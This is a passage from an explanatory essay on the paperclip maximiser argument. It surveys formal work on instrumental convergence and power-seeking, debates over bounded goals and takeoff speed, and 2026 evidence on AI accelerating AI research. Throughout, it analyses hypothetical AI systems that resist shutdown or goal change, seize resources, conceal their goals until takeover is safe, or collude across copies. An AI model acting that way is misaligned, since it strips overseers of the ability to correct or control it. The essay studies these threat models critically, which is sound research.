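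Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. They say an agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. They may be right about rationality, but Omohundro was predicting the behaviour of a machine that picks whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Such a machine would normally refuse a change of goal, whether or not accepting it would be irrational.

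Self-improvement would help a machine whether its goal was making paperclips or researching cancer, since better algorithms would make it better at everything it tried afterwards. Omohundro thought it would be hopeless to forbid this. If designers locked a machine out of its own code, it would try to get past the lock. If they gave it a revulsion to editing itself, it might build another machine to do the editing. He expected a machine to study itself closely before making any changes, because a careless change could alter its goal.

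Resources come last on Omohundro's list, and they bring the machine into conflict with people. A chess robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. A paperclip maximiser needs metal and energy, and a machine that cures cancer needs laboratories, computers and people to test drugs on. Stuart Russell has imagined one that has to find a cure as fast as possible and gives everybody alive several tumours, so that it can test its drugs on all of them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. (AI did help to prove it in November 2026, and the planet is still here.)

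All of this assumes a machine that judges its actions by how well they serve its goals. Omohundro argued that competition and self-improvement push systems towards behaving this way. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and other people can exploit the inconsistency. He expected a self-improving machine to remove such weaknesses until it maximised expected utility. Such a machine gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and chooses the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Philosophers dispute whether advanced machines must be like this, but most of the formal work on instrumental convergence assumes that they will be.

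### Ten outcomes

"Almost any goal" is a claim about proportions, and a small calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose people want to shut a machine down. If it lets them, one particular outcome follows, but if it stays on, it can choose any of nine others. Nobody knows what the machine wants, so each of the ten outcomes is given a random number for how much the machine wants it, drawn independently from the same distribution.

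The machine should accept shutdown only if shutdown has the highest number of the ten. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest number (ignoring ties), so staying on is better for 90% of goals. With a hundred outcomes, the figure would be 99%. The calculation doesn't assume that the machine values its own survival.

The argument assumes that the machine can choose among the nine outcomes that require staying on. If a lottery picked the outcome instead, the machine would compare shutdown with the average of the nine. It would then prefer shutdown half the time, if the values it placed on outcomes were drawn from a symmetric distribution. The 90% also depends on how outcomes are counted. Dividing shutdown into a thousand outcomes, by the exact moment the machine chooses to stop, would reverse the result.

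### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that something similar holds in a broad class of environments. It used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, its actions influence which state comes next, and each state carries a reward. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

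They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent gives future rewards a lot of weight.

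In one of their small environments, an agent at a junction can go left, go right or shut down for good. If it goes right, it can settle in either of two states. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either right-hand state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

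These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. For an agent that cares only about being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most" in a way that doesn't depend on any one distribution. They take any set of rewards, shuffle them among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each outcome. In the ten-outcome example, nine arrangements in ten put the highest reward somewhere other than shutdown, whatever the ten rewards are, as long as one is higher than the rest.

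Their theorems cover far more complicated environments but guarantee less. They show that when one part of an environment contains a copy of another part's options, and certain further conditions hold, at least as many goals favour the larger part as favour the smaller.

The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For any one state where such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' example from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads straight into a ghost and a "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

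Turner and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone else. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so the arrangements of reward that the theorems count equally are not equally likely in practice.

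In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the results beyond optimal agents to ones he called "retargetable". Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if someone can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing its settings. Useful training methods are often retargetable. He also proved that the tendency to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake. At the time, he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%.

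### Why Gallow gets even odds

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a superintelligence called Sia would do if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He separated two claims that Bostrom had conflated, that power would help Sia and that seeking it would be rational for her. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't intend to try to become a billionaire because he thinks the money isn't worth the effort. If Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would be foolish to stop and develop advanced technology first.

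He then proved that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, she is as likely to prefer dancing the Macarena to exterminating humanity as the reverse.

Both that result and the 90% are right, though they seem to contradict each other, and a game of Gallow's shows why. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Given any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. But only one plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin with waiting, so she will very probably wait. Similarly, nine of the ten plans in the earlier example begin with staying on. We can therefore predict her first step from the 90%, but very little about the next. If only one of the nine later outcomes involved wiping out humanity, Sia would choose it for 10% of goals, as often as she would choose shutdown.

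Gallow found three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to favour acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions she tends to keep her desires. She also tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. An act with uncertain results is valued at their average, which is usually middling, while an act with a definite result may give her exactly what she wants or exactly what she doesn't. In one of his examples with three acts, this shifts the odds of her choosing each act from a third to 38%, 33% and 29%.

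He doesn't think these biases add up to a drive for power. A plan to exterminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because it depends on how people respond. A bias towards more choices also differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she will probably play. The case is contrived, since agents that stay alive usually go on making choices, but it shows that a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk death.

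Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for what is right in the thesis without relying on the special assumptions of earlier theorems. He models an agent moving through a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A complete strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries the agent can choose from.

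He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently advanced agent must. Its goals are random in a weak sense. No outcome gets special treatment in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. The ten-outcome example assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, but he doesn't.

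"A wider range of lotteries" can mean several things, and Tarsney proved a different result for each.

| Situation A gives more power than situation B if ... | A random agent that can have either is ... |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more, once the outcomes in B have swapped labels | at least as likely to choose A |
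| A extends B's range in every direction, once the outcomes in B have swapped labels | more likely to choose A |

Swapping labels lets us compare situations that lead to different outcomes. An agent that can guarantee rain has as much power, in this sense, as one that can guarantee snow.

Several of Omohundro's drives follow, with some idealisation. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it has the one lottery that a destroyed agent would have, and others besides. Free information never shrinks the range of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This is close to a theorem by I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion. Money, energy and computing power come nearest to extending the range in every direction, at least if they help with every goal. When more power does extend the range in every direction, any such agent will take at least a small risk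 to get it.

Real choices rarely fit the table, because most options make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proved that no better definition of power can solve this problem completely. Suppose again that there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

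An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the option that rules it out, because it is then certain to get something it likes, compared with a chance of about 92% under the other option. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the option that gives it a 25% chance of that outcome rather than 11%. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which option a random agent would choose. A complete ranking of situations by power therefore can't predict behaviour without some knowledge of what the agents want.

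The difficulty mostly disappears when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent that could gain either will be tempted to try, whatever its goals, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require great sacrifices. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope to dominate and trying carries great risks, the thesis may predict little, and some agents might prefer the equivalent of a quiet private life.

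Tarsney left open how often a random agent would seek power when the attempt might fail. The ten-outcome example can show this roughly. Suppose the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and an attempt to stay on works half the time and otherwise ends in something worth 0 to the machine. The best of the nine outcomes is worth 0.9 on average, so an attempt is worth 0.45 on average, and the share of goals that favour trying falls from 90% to 45%. If the attempt works one time in ten, the share is 9%.

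This links premise 4 to premise 6, that the machine can overpower humanity. The better its chances of succeeding, the more goals give it a reason to try. Anyone who estimates the two premises separately and multiplies the results will probably underestimate the chance that both are true.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and neither will give way. If a group of very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, each has absolute power over the toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. They might predictably want things that make power unattractive, or be well enough aligned that their power does no harm.

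### From useful to catastrophic

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) argues that even an agent that seeks power may be harmless. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if the agents succeeded.

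Thorstad wants money, which would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most of the rest have reasons besides expecting to fail. Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people.

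The usual informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned machines and that misaligned machines would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. Even a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. For the argument to work, a machine must give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh that loss. In his view, the known failures of small systems, such as the agent that collected keys, fall far short of that degree of misalignment.

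He also put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It refused to give anybody tumours and explained why that would be wrong. This is good evidence that the model can identify what people want, but not that it has the same goals. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has shown how ordinary training errors would grow as large as the argument requires.

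He objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues is mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. He also objects that they define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can move freely from any state to any other, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the theorem could accept this as an easy way to make machines safe, or could reply that no sensible agent would care about the difference between one sheep and another. Giving the second answer means admitting that we can predict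 little about what an agent will do from the number of states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents don't act on shuffled versions of their goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes, he would rob her, and there are many other crimes he could commit against her. But he didn't get his values by shuffling them. He got them from his upbringing, so the number of possible crimes doesn't make him likely to commit one. The same might be true of a machine that learned its values from reasonably good training.

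### How much of this paperclips need

Defenders have a good answer to Dreamland. If a machine's goal concerns the outside world, it makes no difference to that goal which sheep the machine counts, but it does matter what the machine does outside. A paperclip maximiser in Dreamland makes no paperclips however many sheep it counts. But this answer requires defenders to stop counting all possible goals equally. It works only for goals about the outside world, so they must then show that AI systems will have such goals.

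They also partly answer Gallow's point about the downsides of seeking power. Some people had suggested to him that acquiring power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He replied that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what the downsides are for Sia without knowing her desires. That is true of boredom or a bad conscience, but the risk of failure falls as a machine becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

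Turner's work on retargetable agents partly answers the complaint about shuffled goals, because it concerns the settings of a decision procedure and doesn't require perfect optimisation. But developers keep the settings that produce good behaviour, and a theorem about shuffling can't establish how reliably this works, because that depends on training.

An advocate of caution doesn't need to show that almost any goal would lead a machine to seek power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so is "more than enough to worry about". That is a fair reply to anyone who finds Gallow's even odds reassuring. But neither philosopher was estimating the odds for a real machine, so the remark doesn't show that they are anywhere near 50%.

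So Goal Realization largely holds, and Thorstad doesn't dispute it. Goal Pursuit holds under certain conditions. An agent that plans ahead, has goals about the outside world and can gain power without giving up or risking much will probably do so, unless it also has a goal that power would undermine. No good argument yet supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as a general claim about intelligent agents. Cappelen and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, agree that the exact strength of the convergence arguments is still under investigation.

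The argument about the paperclip maximiser doesn't depend on the general claim, because the machine's goal is known and nobody has to average over possible goals to work out what it would do. It can always make more paperclips with more metal and energy. It has no second goal to restrain it the way Thorstad's concern for other people keeps him from robbing banks, so it would take over the world if it could do so at an acceptable risk.

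The general claim matters when someone uses the story to predict what real AI systems will do, but even then it can be narrower than "almost any goal". The prediction only requires that the goals developers are likely to produce by mistake resemble the paperclip goal in two ways: more resources always serve them better, and none of the machine's other goals gives it a strong enough reason to leave people in charge.

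## From a wrong goal to the end of humanity

The conclusion that a machine with a reason to seek power would end humanity depends on two more premises: that the machine pursues its goal without limit (premise 5) and that it can overpower humanity (premise 6).

### A million paperclips

One obvious way to make the machine safer is to ask it for fewer paperclips. A company might want only a million, which take about a tonne of steel wire to make.

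In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine told to make at least a million paperclips might not stop at a million. A sensible reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world, so the machine would still assign some tiny probability to having miscounted or having faulty sensors. If making more paperclips lowers the chance that it has fallen short and has no downside for the machine, it will make more. Asking for exactly a million doesn't help, because the machine can keep checking its count instead, and it could turn any amount of material into better instruments for checking.

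Suppose the machine scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It calculates a 99.9% chance that it has finished, so its expected score is 0.999. A recount would catch nine out of ten possible shortfalls, and the machine would then make whatever was missing. That would raise the chance to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009 in expected score, so it recounts. The next recount gains 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the machine never stops.

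Now suppose that the machine loses 0.001 on the same scale with each recount. The first recount would gain only 0.0009, so the machine does not recount. Even an endless series of recounts could gain only 0.001 in total, because the machine started 0.001 short of certainty. If it lost only 0.0001 each time, it would recount once and stop. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that the machine loses nothing by continuing.

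Deciding what to penalise is harder. A penalty for recounting the paperclips won't stop the machine from posting guards or making a spare million, and a penalty for using electricity gives it a reason to get somebody else to do the work. The penalty has to cover every way of raising the probability that the goal has been met. It also has to reflect the harm to people rather than the machine's effort, since a superintelligence might find very harmful things easy. The deadline matters too. If the goal is for a million paperclips to exist on Friday, the machine has no reason to protect them on Saturday, but if they have to exist for ever, it must protect them from rust, thieves and eventually the death of the Sun.

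A limited goal offers some protection even without a charge. The machine with a score of 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 by taking over the world. If an attempt has a 1% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing, it does better not to try. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would give up a certain million for a one-in-a-million chance of 10<sup>30</sup>, because the gamble is worth 10<sup>24</sup> paperclips on average. So a limited goal restrains a machine unless its takeover is almost certain to succeed, or it expects people to scrap its paperclips if it does nothing.

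### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. A satisficing machine might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Running a small factory would qualify, but so would conquering the world, and the rule gives the machine no reason to prefer one over the other. Bostrom pointed out that the first acceptable plan an artificial mind thinks of may not be the one that seems natural to a person. Armstrong wrote in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, since that would also meet its standard.

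Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful rule in 2016. Her "quantilizer" starts with the plans that people might produce, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. If one human plan in a million would be catastrophic, the machine has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic plan, even if all such plans rank in the top 1%. The guarantee weakens as the top fraction shrinks, and if the machine picks from the top millionth, every plan left could be catastrophic.

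Other researchers have tried penalising side effects. The machine compares the results of acting with the results of doing nothing, and loses reward according to the difference. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed how this can go wrong, using a machine that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Once it has the reward, it may put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing. Turner's version penalises changes in the machine's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which discourages it from gaining power. This worked in small simulated worlds, but in a real economy almost any useful action changes what the machine can do next, and so would be penalised too.

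All of these proposals assume that developers can put the rule into the machine. If training can produce a machine that pursues keys instead of open chests, it can also produce one with a distorted version of a rule about side effects. The proposals show that an intelligent machine need not pursue its goal without limit, but not that the machines people build will have the right limits.

### When values are only slightly wrong

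Yudkowsky has argued that a machine whose goals nearly match human values may still be close to a paperclip maximiser, because human value is fragile and losing just one part of it could make the whole future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this claim in the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024).

Yudkowsky's examples include a future in which nobody gets bored, so everyone repeats one perfect experience for ever, and a thriving civilisation in which nobody is conscious. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. The examples don't show that every small error would be a disaster.

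The closest thing he finds to a formal argument comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Ordinary hospitals with the most satisfied patients probably give good care, but of all possible hospitals, the one with the highest satisfaction scores might keep its patients drugged. A machine that searches through many more possibilities than people do is likely to find cases like this. If the score is completely unrelated to real value in those cases, even a perfect score is no evidence of real value, and the result should be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, or as paperclips.

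Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because its defenders would need to explain when and why similar goals lead to very different outcomes. He also applies it to humans, such as classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most things in ordinary life, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. If small differences were always fatal, most people would be paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view, and you couldn't even trust yourself after a book had changed you slightly. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people with such power would create a much better future than one full of paperclips.

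He thinks much of the danger comes from imagining that any single agent becomes dictator of the universe and then optimises it as hard as possible. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because nobody has had that much power. But he warns against taking too much comfort from this, because a world shared by staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers might have no dictator, yet humans could still all die if they had nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves.

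A reader of the essay replied that ordinary population growth also adds people with different values, and he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This is a good answer to the view that every additional agent with different values is a threat. He admitted that the argument might not hold if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

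### How one machine could get ahead of everyone

Small errors in a machine's values are most dangerous if it gains nearly absolute power. A machine would gain such power, in Bostrom's account, mainly through an intelligence explosion. In his 2014 book, he described the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, each improvement speeds up the next.

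This leads to an explosion only if the work doesn't get harder too quickly. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes it work twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into four years, though physical limits would stop them long before that. If each doubling needs twice as much work, they all take a year. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

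Bostrom thought the change from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take anything from minutes to decades, though he considered a very slow change unlikely. How long it takes largely determines whether one system ends up without a rival. A laboratory six months ahead of its competitors will finish before they begin if the change takes a week, but its lead will hardly matter if the change takes twenty years.

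A system far enough ahead could gain what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely. It might then establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In his scenario, the machine hides its intentions while it improves itself and prepares, and it strikes only when nobody can resist effectively. He suggested it might use tiny factories to make nerve gas or swarms of robots, but he expected a superintelligence to find something better. The scenario is one of the more speculative parts of the book, because new physical technology usually takes experiments, materials and time, however fast its designer thinks.

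### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology, was working at Bostrom's institute when he argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He imagined a large collection of services, in which one system designs a circuit, another tests it and another looks for security flaws. Each has a task, a budget and a deadline, and stops when it has delivered the result. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, while people decided what to build. A company could use such services to design a factory and order steel without creating a machine whose goal was to make paperclips.

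The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools like these, because a system that makes its own plans and gathers its own data gets more done than one that waits for instructions. The market has largely moved towards agents, as he predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

Drexler was still right that highly capable systems can do limited jobs. Most of today's agents finish a task and stop, and different copies work for different people. But the copies often share one model. If training has given that model a bad goal, the copy that checks a design may have the same goal as the copy that produced it. Drexler recommended using systems that differ from each other, partly to make collusion harder. That advice matters more now that a few general models do many jobs.

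### Would the machine fear its successor?

The economist Joshua Gans described a different obstacle in 2018. To take over the world, a paperclip maximiser would need to become very good at gaining power, and Gans supposed that it would build another AI specialised in that task. But the second AI would pursue power rather than paperclips, and it might turn on its maker. The paperclip maximiser would then have the same problem with the second AI that humans have with the AIs they build. If it were clever enough to recognise this, it would not build the second AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib made a similar argument about self-improvement in 2024.

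This argument requires the machine to be unable to pass on its own goal. It might find this easier than humans do, because it could copy itself, add more hardware or do better research on the problem. But a trained machine may not understand its own goals any better than its developers do, so Gans's obstacle could be real for a while.

The risk that a successor won't share its goal would restrain some machines much more than others. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make a billion paperclips without a successor and 10<sup>30</sup> with one that shares its goal. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is better than one in 10<sup>21</sup>. A machine whose goal is only a million paperclips would never take that risk, but it was less dangerous to begin with. Developers may also build the successor themselves. A machine that expects them to replace it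 next year can't protect its goal just by refusing to help.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that humans became powerful largely through their tools, which in future will include AI. They doubt that machines could greatly outperform well-equipped people at forecasting events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

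They also answer the paperclip story directly. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Like Pinker's objection, this argument addresses the worry about a machine that takes instructions too literally, but not the worry about one that behaves well only until it no longer needs its owners' approval.

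Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading faster than this comparison suggests, because many people used chatbots at work without waiting for their employers' permission. AI laboratories are an even better example, because they can use their latest model to write code on the day it is ready, while a hospital has good reasons to spend years testing a new system.

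The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger general AI arrives, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. So a large part of their disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, and there is now some evidence on that from inside the AI laboratories.

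### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet". So the evidence from 2026 is about how much AI helps human researchers.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) came out in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in AI progress, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory put down to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote over 75% of its production code, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

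In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark and the report can both be true, because if progress keeps getting harder, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace. However, he was giving an opinion in an interview, while the report had measurements.

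The evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

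In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, argues that a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and computing power matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to get that result. She guesses that the boost is now about tenfold, because the easy ideas run out sooner. If the boost keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

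That extrapolation depends on AI being the main cause of the acceleration, which others dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more computing power. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but twice as much if computing power also doubles. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

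In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same training method later. If so, the jump would happen once and not compound. This explanation fits the public data well, but METR also saw private data.

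OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figure comes from 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, and a fall in loss doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

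In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what makes them useful. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, although computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for research. If he is right, a laboratory could make rapid progress without waiting for new data centres. Kaplan wants companies to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment.

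An intelligence explosion driven by software alone might still run into limits. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so they would help less if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

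AI is probably speeding up research at some laboratories, but nobody has shown that the effect will compound. A doubling of pace over a year is also much slower than the takeoff in days that Bostrom considered possible. The speed-up could be an early stage of something faster or a one-off gain.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

The original paperclip story needs something like a sudden jump in ability. One machine has to get so far ahead that neither people nor other AIs with different goals can stop it, and its makers have to miss the mistake in its goal until then. A gradual rise gives people more chances to find mistakes in weaker systems and rival systems time to catch up.

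The broader argument can hold without a sudden jump in intelligence. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图*, describes a Google DeepMind report in which superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever exceeded human level. If a thousand copies of such a model grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years, all sharing what they know and thinking much faster than people. Bostrom didn't count companies as superintelligent because they aren't unified enough, but copies of one model would be far more alike than a company's employees are, and they could all share the same bad goal.

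In such a world, people might hand over power voluntarily. A company that let AI run its factories could undercut one that didn't, and armies and governments would feel similar pressure. Each step could look sensible, and people might discover the machines' real goals only when it was too late to take the power back. All else being equal, this version is less likely than a single undetected mistake, because developers would have to miss or ignore the same kind of flaw through several generations of AI. But the flaw would be hard to find if the machines had good reasons to hide it.

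A machine with the modest goal of making a million paperclips, and a 99.9% chance of doing so without a takeover, would attempt one only if the risk of failure were below 0.1%. If its capabilities rose slowly, cooperating could remain its best option for years, and its good behaviour in those years wouldn't reveal what it would do once the risk had fallen.

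## What experiments and incidents with current AI systems show

Good behaviour by today's AI systems is weak evidence that their successors will be safe, because a machine may behave well only while it has to. Bad behaviour is more informative, but only some kinds of it support the paperclip argument.

Evidence for the argument would include a system consistently pursuing one goal at the expense of everything else, including its instructions and other people's property. It would also include a system seeking money, access or computing power that nobody had asked it to get, especially if it tried harder when these things were more useful. Resistance to shutdown or correction would count too. The strongest evidence would be a system that kept pursuing a goal after its task had ended, or however much it had already achieved, because a system can disregard everything else while doing a task without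 being a maximiser.

The argument would be weaker if one sentence in the prompt could remove a system's goal, if the system's mistakes did not tend toward any particular outcome, or if it stopped when told to. Some cases are weak evidence either way. Language models are trained on many stories about AIs that resist being shut down, and when a test resembles the beginning of such a story, a model may simply continue it.

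### A test named after the paperclips

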